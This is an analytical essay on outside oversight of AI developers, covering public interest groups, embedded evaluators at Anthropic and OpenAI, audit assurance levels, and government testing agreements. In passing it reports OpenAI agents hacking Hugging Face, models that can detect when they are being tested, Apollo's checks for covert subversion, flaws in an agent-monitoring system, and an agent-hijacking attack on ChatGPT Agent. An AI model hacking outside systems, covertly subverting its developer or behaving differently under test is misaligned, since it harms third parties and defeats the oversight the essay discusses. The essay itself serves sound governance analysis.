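Compare two groups. A careful one catches 60 per cent of evasions and falsely accuses 10 per cent of honest firms. Skipping the test is then worth −5 and running it −2.5, so the firm runs it. A more aggressive group catches 90 per cent of evasions but also accuses 60 per cent of honest firms. Skipping is now worth −12.5 and running the test −15, so the firm skips it. The aggressive group catches more cheats and does firms more damage, yet it gives them a reason to cheat. Hostility may make a group look harder, but it needs access to find evasions and accuracy to make honesty worthwhile. (The game ignores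 the possibility that a firm afraid of exposure will write less down, which would lower p.)

Ayres and Braithwaite similarly argue that when regulators shut groups out, the groups lack information and so sometimes attack firms that are cooperating and sometimes leave cheating firms alone. Both mistakes make cheating more attractive. In their model, a group that knows nothing about a firm's conduct does best by always attacking.

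Models of the media and AI raise the same problem. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), media that don't investigate AI developers give users random recommendations. Random accusations in the invented game would make p equal to q, so they would deter nobody at any level of hostility. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) finds that when commentators lose little by being wrong and gain little by being right, accurate reporting collapses and unsafe development increases.

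In the second of these models, regulators don't invest properly in checking developers themselves when the media can investigate developers correctly, which is awkward for tripartism. In the invented game, the group makes the regulator stricter because exposure embarrasses the regulator too. A group that only investigated firms might instead give the regulator an excuse to do less. These results come from models, not observations of regulators, but they suggest that a group should watch the regulator as well as the firm.

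### Captured groups, zealots and groups that represent nobody

A firm could try to capture the group too. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that this has often happened, and a second watchdog overseeing the group could also be captured. They propose making the group's position contestable, an idea from economics, where a company with few competitors may keep its prices down for fear that a new one will enter the market. Similarly, rival groups could compete for the seat, members could vote out a captured representative, and dissatisfied members could leave and start another group.

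This doesn't require most members to pay attention. One of the two had run the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which placed representatives on many government committees. Few people read the representatives' reports, but enough did that the federation occasionally removed a representative. Still, Ayres and Braithwaite concede that few real markets are contestable and that contestable influence is no easier to arrange.

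*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that they do not take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough. This objection has some force in AI. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, and ten described companies influencing academics by steering research or promoting particular researchers. The interviews record what experts believe and do not measure capture. But if companies do shape the research that outside groups rely on, replacing one group with another may not help much, because the new group will read the same research. Wei and colleagues recommend non-industry funding, stronger watchdogs and stronger public advocates.

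The opposite worry is that the group will be too zealous, since campaigners who turn conciliatory may lose supporters, as Fung and Wright pointed out. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that excluded groups pursue symbolic victories because they can't get anything else, and that groups with real influence would have something to lose by being unreasonable. They cite the trade union confederations of Australia and Sweden, which were powerful and usually preferred negotiation to confrontation. A zealous group would also have to persuade a judge.

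Ayres and Braithwaite had mixed evidence. Scholz had found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective in American states where labour was more involved. They answer that he measured involvement by counting complaints, that poor enforcement may cause complaints, and that a right to complain is much weaker than a seat at the negotiating table. These replies are reasonable, but they don't show that a seat would make a group more moderate.

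Joseph Rees's study of a cooperative safety programme on American building sites offers better support for formal rights. Committees of workers and managers settled most problems quickly, often without asking what the rules required. But in serious disputes, managers sometimes imposed their view and workers deferred. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude from this study and Australian research that weak or apathetic groups are a bigger problem than zealous ones.

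A group may also represent only its own staff. Ayres and Braithwaite don't think anyone can define the public interest in advance, so they ask the group to argue about what it is rather than embody it. They would deny rights to groups without internal democracy and be ready to replace a group that loses support. In their notes they mention two ways to choose groups. Political parties could name in their election platforms the groups they would recognise, or every citizen could receive a voucher to give to a group, with the most popular groups getting the seats. Either would be better than leaving the choice to a minister, who might prefer a group that causes no trouble.

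Choosing which group gets the seat would be particularly hard in AI. Ayres and Braithwaite assume that most regulatory laws have a suitable group, because legislatures rarely pass laws that threaten business unless someone campaigns for them. Companies can make voluntary commitments without such a campaign. Groups worried about engineered pandemics, lost jobs or discrimination could each claim the seat, and they might want the testers to look for different things.

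### The three rights in an AI testing agreement

Suppose a government institute agrees with a developer to test an unreleased model, and a public interest group receives all three rights.

The right to information would conflict most with security. Test results might include a working cyberattack, help with a biological weapon or a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Giving these to every member of a group would be close to publishing them. The developer would also object to sharing details of an unreleased product. But the group would not need to see any of this to learn which kinds of test the institute ran, how long it had, what access the developer refused, and whether the developer fixed the problems testers found. Reporting that a developer had refused access would rarely help an attacker.

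Representatives with security clearance could see more of the evidence, but their groups' members could not. If a representative says that a model is safe, the members cannot tell whether she has judged well or betrayed their interests, so secrecy weakens the contestability that is supposed to protect the group from capture. Clearing representatives from two rival groups would help, as would letting each publish a dissent that omits the sensitive evidence.

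A seat in negotiations raises fewer security problems. The group would not need to learn how to carry out an attack to argue about what the institute should test, how much time it needs and what should happen after a bad result. Release dates and product plans are commercially sensitive, but a confidentiality agreement could cover them. Ayres and Braithwaite also allow the parties to meet in pairs, as long as everyone can discuss the final agreement openly.

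The larger obstacle is that a developer can refuse to sign an agreement that gives a critic a seat. Recent AI governance proposals are generally more modest. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes that civil society organisations report risks and take part in public oversight. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) goes further, asking governments to guarantee consultation, access to the forums where decisions are made and protection from political retribution. Governments that offered these guarantees would still need a way to get developers to participate.

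The right to sue need not conflict with secrecy, since a judge could examine sensitive evidence in private. American law already allows private citizens to sue contractors who defraud the government, and Ayres and Braithwaite note that many of these cases involved defence contractors. Their proposal gives a group the same power to enforce a law as the regulator has, but a voluntary commitment is not a law, so the group would have nothing to enforce. To change that, the developer could agree to a contract that the group can enforce, or a legislature could turn part of the commitment into a legal duty, such as the duty to publish a safety framework and follow it.

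## The case for independent evaluators who are not opponents

In the autumn of 2026, two AI developers gave access to outsiders who were not professional critics. Anthropic gave staff of METR, the nonprofit that indexes companies' safety frameworks, laptops, desks and access to its internal systems. OpenAI then signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. Supporters of such arrangements think outsiders' knowledge, access and freedom to publish what they see matter more than whether they oppose the company.

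### Why an evaluator might do better than an opponent

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing more would only partly close the information gap, because companies have good reasons to keep many details secret and interpreting those details takes expertise. They also think outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work. If both points are correct, an outside expert has to see the secret material and tell everyone else what it means.

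A campaign group is badly placed to check an AI company's safety claims. The company expects the group to use any findings against it, so its lawyers will limit what the group sees and its employees will be careful about what they say. It is easier for the company to admit an evaluator who wants to know whether a claim is true, and an engineer may be more willing to tell that evaluator about a test that went wrong. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

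Insurers and ministers may also find a neutral evaluator's verdict more useful than an opponent's. They expect a group that exists to oppose a company to criticise it, so they learn little when it does. They would learn a great deal from its praise, but opponents rarely offer any. An evaluator that has cleared some models and faulted others gives them more reason to take each result seriously.

The evidence is often ambiguous, too. In 2026 METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. In an adversarial process, each side would be tempted to choose the interpretation that suited it. An evaluator who is not an opponent can ask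 the people who ran the experiments which interpretation they believe and why. If false accusations make honest behaviour less worthwhile, as in the game with a regulator, a firm and a group, an evaluator who is slow to accuse may also deter cheating better than one who accuses everybody.

A neutral evaluator can still be critical. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI before leaving in 2022. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that she thought a neutral third party should develop tests for AI. She also described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective outside the company.

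### What an audit would examine

Brundage and colleagues want independent experts to verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, and to judge the developers' practices against their own policies, the law and industry best practice. They don't assume that companies are honest.

Their audits would cover four kinds of risk. People might misuse a model deliberately, for example to carry out a cyberattack. The model might do something its developer didn't intend. Someone might steal the model or its users' data. The fourth is social harm, such as chatbots encouraging self-harm or people becoming addicted to AI.

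An auditor would examine the whole company as well as its models, because a model that passes every test can still cause harm if the company guards it badly or ignores its own safety staff. The auditor might therefore need to see how the company trains its models and divides its computing power among projects, and to read its records of safety decisions. The auditor would also interview staff. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

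Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine more of the company. Auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important only at the fourth level.

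They recommend the first level, which they call the peak of current practice, as a baseline for advanced AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, so the best audits available can't rule out serious deception, and a company that lies well might pass one. Better techniques could eventually fix this, but until then auditors will partly depend on employees willing to tell them when the official account is wrong.

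Under the proposal, auditors would also disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit work and industry jobs. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and the proposal calls for an urgent search for alternatives to having the company pay. Auditors would choose their own measures, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. An audit would lapse when its assumptions stopped being true, for example after a major change to the model. The board, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version.

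Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do independent evaluations and would benefit if more were done. These contributors also know better than most people what companies have refused to show evaluators.

None of this makes a company accept an audit. Brundage and colleagues look to governments for much of the pressure to do so. They suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems and settle insurers' questions about covering AI risks. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

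### Why testing the finished model comes too late

Joint evaluations often take place shortly before a model's release. A January 2025 post in METR's *Updates* argues that this is an inadequate way to manage risk, because models can be dangerous before the public can use them. A thief can steal a model as soon as it exists. The company's own staff might misuse it, or the company might use it on its own code and networks for months before selling it. By the time an evaluator arrives, the company may also have fixed a launch date and be reluctant to hear bad news.

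Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive or work against people, has agreed to examine OpenAI's models from training onwards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the four claims that Apollo will assess. All four concern subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions.

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
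- Strong tests and red-teaming do not draw out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- If a model did reason its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Someone with only the finished model could test the second claim but would struggle to test the others. Checking the first requires knowing what was in the training data and what the training rewarded, and checking the third requires logs of what models did inside the company. Even the second is hard to settle from outside, because recent models can often detect when they are being tested.

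For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI's internal use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own for an extended period. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

### The conditions that evaluators want

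On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. To let others verify the slowdown, he proposed that each leading company take in embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with ongoing access close to an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would follow.

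Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They welcomed the idea and asked for at least five things.

- **Independence.** The company must not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on what it finds.
- **Several evaluators.** The company should admit organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
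- **Openness.** Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact a report for a limited time and only for reasons such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
- **Protection from retaliation.** An evaluator that reaches an unflattering conclusion should not face a vindictive lawsuit or lose its funding.
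- **Access.** Evaluators should see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties, and should be able to talk candidly to staff one to one.

The signatories wrote their conditions on the assumption that a company may want to choose a friendly evaluator, bury a bad result or punish whoever produced it. The conditions therefore give evaluators some of the protection an opponent would want, without requiring them to oppose the company. The signatories also describe embedded evaluation as a complement to wider public transparency and access for other researchers, not a replacement for them.

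The letter has no legal force, so each condition depends on what an evaluator can negotiate.

### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend).

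Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

The company had wanted more control than this. According to CNA, Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published its own proposals, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication and disclosure of any limits on access.

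These terms come close to the forum's conditions on publication and access, although the ban on seeing model architecture goes beyond the exceptions in the letter. Anthropic is further from meeting the condition on admitting several evaluators, because only METR has this much freedom. The company is creating three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

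METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But it accepts free access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which companies measure and sell model use. In August 2026, METR said it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it seems unlikely to depend on any single developer's tokens to survive.

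### A report with most of its best evidence removed

METR had already begun studying Anthropic's research speed when Amodei wrote his essay, and Anthropic treats the study as separate from the embedded arrangement. The study is the best evidence so far of how redaction works when the company cooperates and the evaluator is well funded.

METR analysed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. In a report published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that AI itself accounted for much of the difference. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

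METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It did so and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contains.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give competitors a "roadmap", increasing the danger that METR was worried about. His argument is reasonable, and it would justify redacting almost anything important about how AI research gets faster. The forum's conditions might not have prevented these redactions, since they allow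 redactions to protect intellectual property and public safety.

The episode is only a mild test of METR's freedom. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so an outside finding that its technology was improving quickly was not obviously bad for business. But METR's staff did go further than the company had. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" in research. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

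An earlier review gives some evidence that evaluators can change what a company says. In May 2026, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from its models automating research (METR, 2026). It released an original and an updated version, explained how they differed, and said it expected Anthropic to revise its public report as the updated review anticipated. It also promised another review if the revision contained anything that materially affected its opinion. METR did this without campaigning or threatening to sue, although changing a report is easier than changing how a company trains its models.

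### What outsiders could see at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records about the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR published its account on 26 August, describing it in the title as a "brief" investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators, later said they had revealed the scale of the incident. Outsiders without access to OpenAI's records could have seen what happened to Hugging Face's systems, but not the agents' reasoning or their messages to one another.

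Separately, METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test the system that the company uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

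OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary because the evaluators, METR and Redwood, had agreed to publish no more than that. OpenAI could redact the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

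The same two organisations thus had quite different freedom to inform the public in two pieces of work at OpenAI in one summer. Their expertise and attitude to the company were presumably the same in both, but the agreements differed, and OpenAI had to consent to each.

### The October dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

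Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He said he received no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes his account at length. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be fired next.

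OpenAI's research leaders gave a very different account, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full. They said that a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter to the company. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, promised to forgive mistakes made in good faith, and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors. They declined to go into detail, saying the company generally keeps employment matters private.

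The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. An employee can break a confidentiality policy while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a policy selectively. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later, so it did not end the relationship, though it may have pulled back in less obvious ways.

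The effect on other employees may matter more to evaluators than the truth about these three. Someone at OpenAI who is unsure what she may tell an evaluator now has a strong reason to say less, whichever account she believes. In its letter, the forum asks companies to protect evaluators from retaliation and to allow candid conversations with staff, but it includes no separate condition protecting the employees who speak to them. This is a serious gap because evaluators working at the lower levels of assurance can't rule out deception by other means.

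### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced the first phase of what it calls embedded assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz quote the announcement and describe each assessor's task.

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
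| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for what it does), followed by a test of its monitoring |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss or could do better |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to help find and fix problems |

OpenAI promised access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. In September Altman had promised "employee-like access". Mowshowitz was glad OpenAI had chosen credible organisations without being forced to, but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the Accord, which Mowshowitz found plausible. He took its silence about the September pledge as a sign that the company was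 retreating from it.

The clearest shortfall is in access to employees. OpenAI has approved a list of people Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She invited people to imagine being an "employee" under those restrictions.

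Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. These terms are better than those of the summer pilot.

Apollo also can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule might stop Apollo from publishing gossip or misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what Apollo can report from employees, the source most likely to contradict the company.

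OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" and said the company now wanted to abandon it quietly. But OpenAI has called the agreements a first phase, and if later phases bring wider access, his reading will look too harsh.

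Goodfire fits the idea of an independent evaluator least well. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work, and he cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A contractor can make models safer, but the public would not learn much from its work about whether OpenAI had kept a promise.

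It is unclear how much of the companies' openness came from outside pressure. In October 2025, long before the Hugging Face attack, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risks, so some access grew out of ordinary cooperation. But Altman made his promise after the attack had alarmed the public and a rival had made the same promise, and ITPro thought political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. Evaluators could gain access without being opponents, though other people's opposition may have helped them.

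### The argument over METR's independence

The harshest criticism came a month before Anthropic published its terms, when Gyges (2026) said in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check.

Gyges's main objection is that people at METR and Anthropic move in the same social circles. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people they were auditing would generally have to withdraw, and Gyges thinks METR would probably fail the same test.

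Gyges also doesn't accept that an evaluator who takes free tokens from AI companies is financially independent, because tokens are the main product those companies sell. Some of METR's donations are linked to Anthropic too. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, which got the money from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient funds AI nonprofits, and its main backers have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant the money to reach METR, but concedes that this can't be proved.

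Gyges also points out that METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic's terms later confirmed that the team would be small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents, and that whatever they failed to review would never appear in a press release. He still preferred the arrangement to nothing. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic, calling it exactly the sort of oversight people had been asking for.

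Supporters of METR have reasonable answers to some of these criticisms. Few people can judge whether an advanced model is dangerous, many of them learned how at AI companies, and they tend to know one another. An accountant's standard of independence might exclude most of the people with the skill to do the work. If METR refused free tokens, it would have to pay the company for access to its models or test them less. The terms Anthropic announced in October are also stronger than Gyges had reason to expect, because they let METR publish without permission.

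These answers explain the conflicts but don't remove them. A friend of the people under review may be honest and still find their explanations more convincing than a stranger would. METR could reduce the problem by choosing staff without close ties to Anthropic for this work, or by hiring an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, as Gyges suggests. Admitting a second evaluator with different funders and friends would reduce it more.

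Anthropic's other choices may not supply an independent evaluator. It is arranging for Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to test its models and check that they behave as intended. Faculty would bring staff and resources that a nonprofit lacks. But Accenture makes money by helping other companies adopt new technology, and a consultancy that installs a developer's models for its clients depends on that developer in a way that METR does not. The forum's first condition would exclude any evaluator that does other significant business with the company. An auditor can therefore be outside the social circle that worries Gyges and still have a larger commercial reason to be lenient.

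### Bank examiners and invited guests

Amodei's essay cited a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Anthropic used the same comparison in October. The comparison fits the daily work well, because resident examiners and embedded evaluators both learn a complicated business from inside and can notice problems before they appear in an annual report.

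Independent evaluators such as METR lack the powers of a bank examiner. An American bank examiner works for a public agency that is legally entitled to see the bank's records. The agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it, and in serious cases remove its managers. The bank can't dismiss the examiner. METR works at Anthropic at the company's invitation, and no law obliges Anthropic to let it stay. METR can't compel Anthropic to produce a document, delay a release or fix a fault.

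Gyges thinks the comparison is misleading enough to undermine attempts at real regulation, because it might persuade people that such oversight already exists. Krell made the more practical point that large banks have teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades.

Evaluators like METR can tell the public what they think, whereas bank examination reports are generally confidential, and the public may not learn what the examiner thought until after a bank has failed, if then. If Anthropic threw METR out after a critical report, METR could say so, and the company would have to explain itself to customers, investors and its own staff. This gives METR some protection, but nobody has yet tested how much. It works only while enough people outside the company are paying attention and some of them have the power to act. In the same week that OpenAI announced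 its four assessors, for example, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can order OpenAI to change its conduct, which none of the assessors can do.

A company could narrow the gap without waiting for a law. Gyges suggests that Anthropic could have signed a contract giving a professional auditor enforceable oversight powers beyond the right to publish. The contract might guarantee the auditor a fixed term, or let it finish an investigation the company would rather stop. Anthropic would then have to break a contract to remove an unwelcome auditor, rather than just withdraw an invitation as it could now.

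## The case for direct cooperation between government and industry

The Trump administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised this approach on 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the Accord. Direct cooperation requires only the government and a company. Officials explain their concerns, the company tests its model or lets officials test it, and the two sides discuss what to do about the results. An outside auditor may help, but campaign groups need not be involved.

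### Why officials and companies might do better together

Companies know things about their models that a government would need years to learn. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy write that people who can test advanced models properly will be the scarcest resource for any oversight body, and that this expertise is increasingly found in private companies. Two of the three are former senior AI officials in the American government. Even if a court order gets the government a copy of a model, it is unlikely to make an engineer volunteer a strange result.

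Detailed rules also go out of date. The National Law Review points out that a law prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete, whereas a duty to have effective controls and get them tested might last much longer. Companies and officials can correct a voluntary text quickly. In 2023, they took two months to close a gap in the White House commitments, and Congress rarely amends a law that fast. But this is an argument against detailed rules, and a legislature could require effective controls without specifying them.

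Some test results are too dangerous to share widely. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that no inspection of a stockbroker has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. A body with early access to every leading developer's models would routinely produce such information and be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Limiting access to a few officials and engineers reduces this risk, but it also means few people can judge whether the company responded well, and most of them helped negotiate the response.

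Trust may also give officials earlier access to models. A company that expects every awkward result to end up in a lawsuit has a reason to run fewer tests and write less down. If it expects help instead, it has less to lose by showing officials an unfinished model. Sam Altman of OpenAI makes a similar argument about accidents, which he considers unavoidable with any new technology. In CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, he calls for "a great culture of transparent reporting about them", so that companies can learn from small accidents and perhaps avoid catastrophic ones.

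Good relations have not always brought early access, though, as British testers found after the Bletchley summit.

Competition gives companies another reason to cooperate. A developer that spends an extra month on safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, so developers might welcome a delay that applied to all of them. Altman said he wanted the industry to coordinate and "make sure we have enough time to do this safely".

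### How the testing agreements work

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, design their own tests, but developers strongly influence what they can test. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. Both institutes focus on threats to public safety and national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model that does well in their tests may still discriminate against job applicants or give bad medical advice.

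Testers may also get access late. President Trump's June 2026 order allows for up to 30 days of access before release, but even the full 30 days would leave little time to retrain a model that has a dangerous ability.

The order also required officials to write a framework for these voluntary reviews by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that, according to a White House official, they finished on time. Semafor expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way. Two months is quick for a government, and this speed is one attraction of cooperation.

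On 4 August, the White House discussed the framework with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that the White House had no plan yet to make the details public, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that it would not publish the framework. Semafor pointed out that a developer left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to volunteer for a review without knowing what the review involved. Outsiders also can't tell whether a developer that passes has met a demanding standard or an easy one. The British institute, by contrast, publishes findings and testing tools.

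An institute can tell a developer about a bad test result, but the developer decides what to do, because neither institute can block a release. A government could still put pressure on the developer if it warned the public, stopped buying the company's products or proposed a law, so the developer has some reason to take the testers seriously.

In one example of direct cooperation, OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could have taken control of the computer it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

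Cooperation worked as well as it can here, because government testers found a problem the company had missed and the company fixed it. But the case was easy, since the repair was quick and OpenAI had no reason to want a product that criminals could hijack. We can learn little from it about what a developer would do if testers found a problem that would take six months to fix, or one that mainly endangered people who were not its customers.

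### The four layers of the Accord

The Accord applies the cooperative approach to all of a company's safety work. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the text. The Accord begins with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and then sets out four layers of control.

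| Layer | What the company promises | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and to stop models hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | How effective the controls must be |
| Internal team | To give a team the power to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can stop a release |
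| External auditor or evaluator | To work with an independent outsider who assesses whether the controls operate as intended | Who qualifies, what counts as independent, how to test, and whether anyone publishes the results |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that someone fixes any problems | What the directors must do about a serious finding |

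The auditor assesses only whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A company could therefore adopt a weak control, run it as planned and get a good report. A conscientious auditor might object that the control was inadequate, but the Accord doesn't require auditors to judge that.

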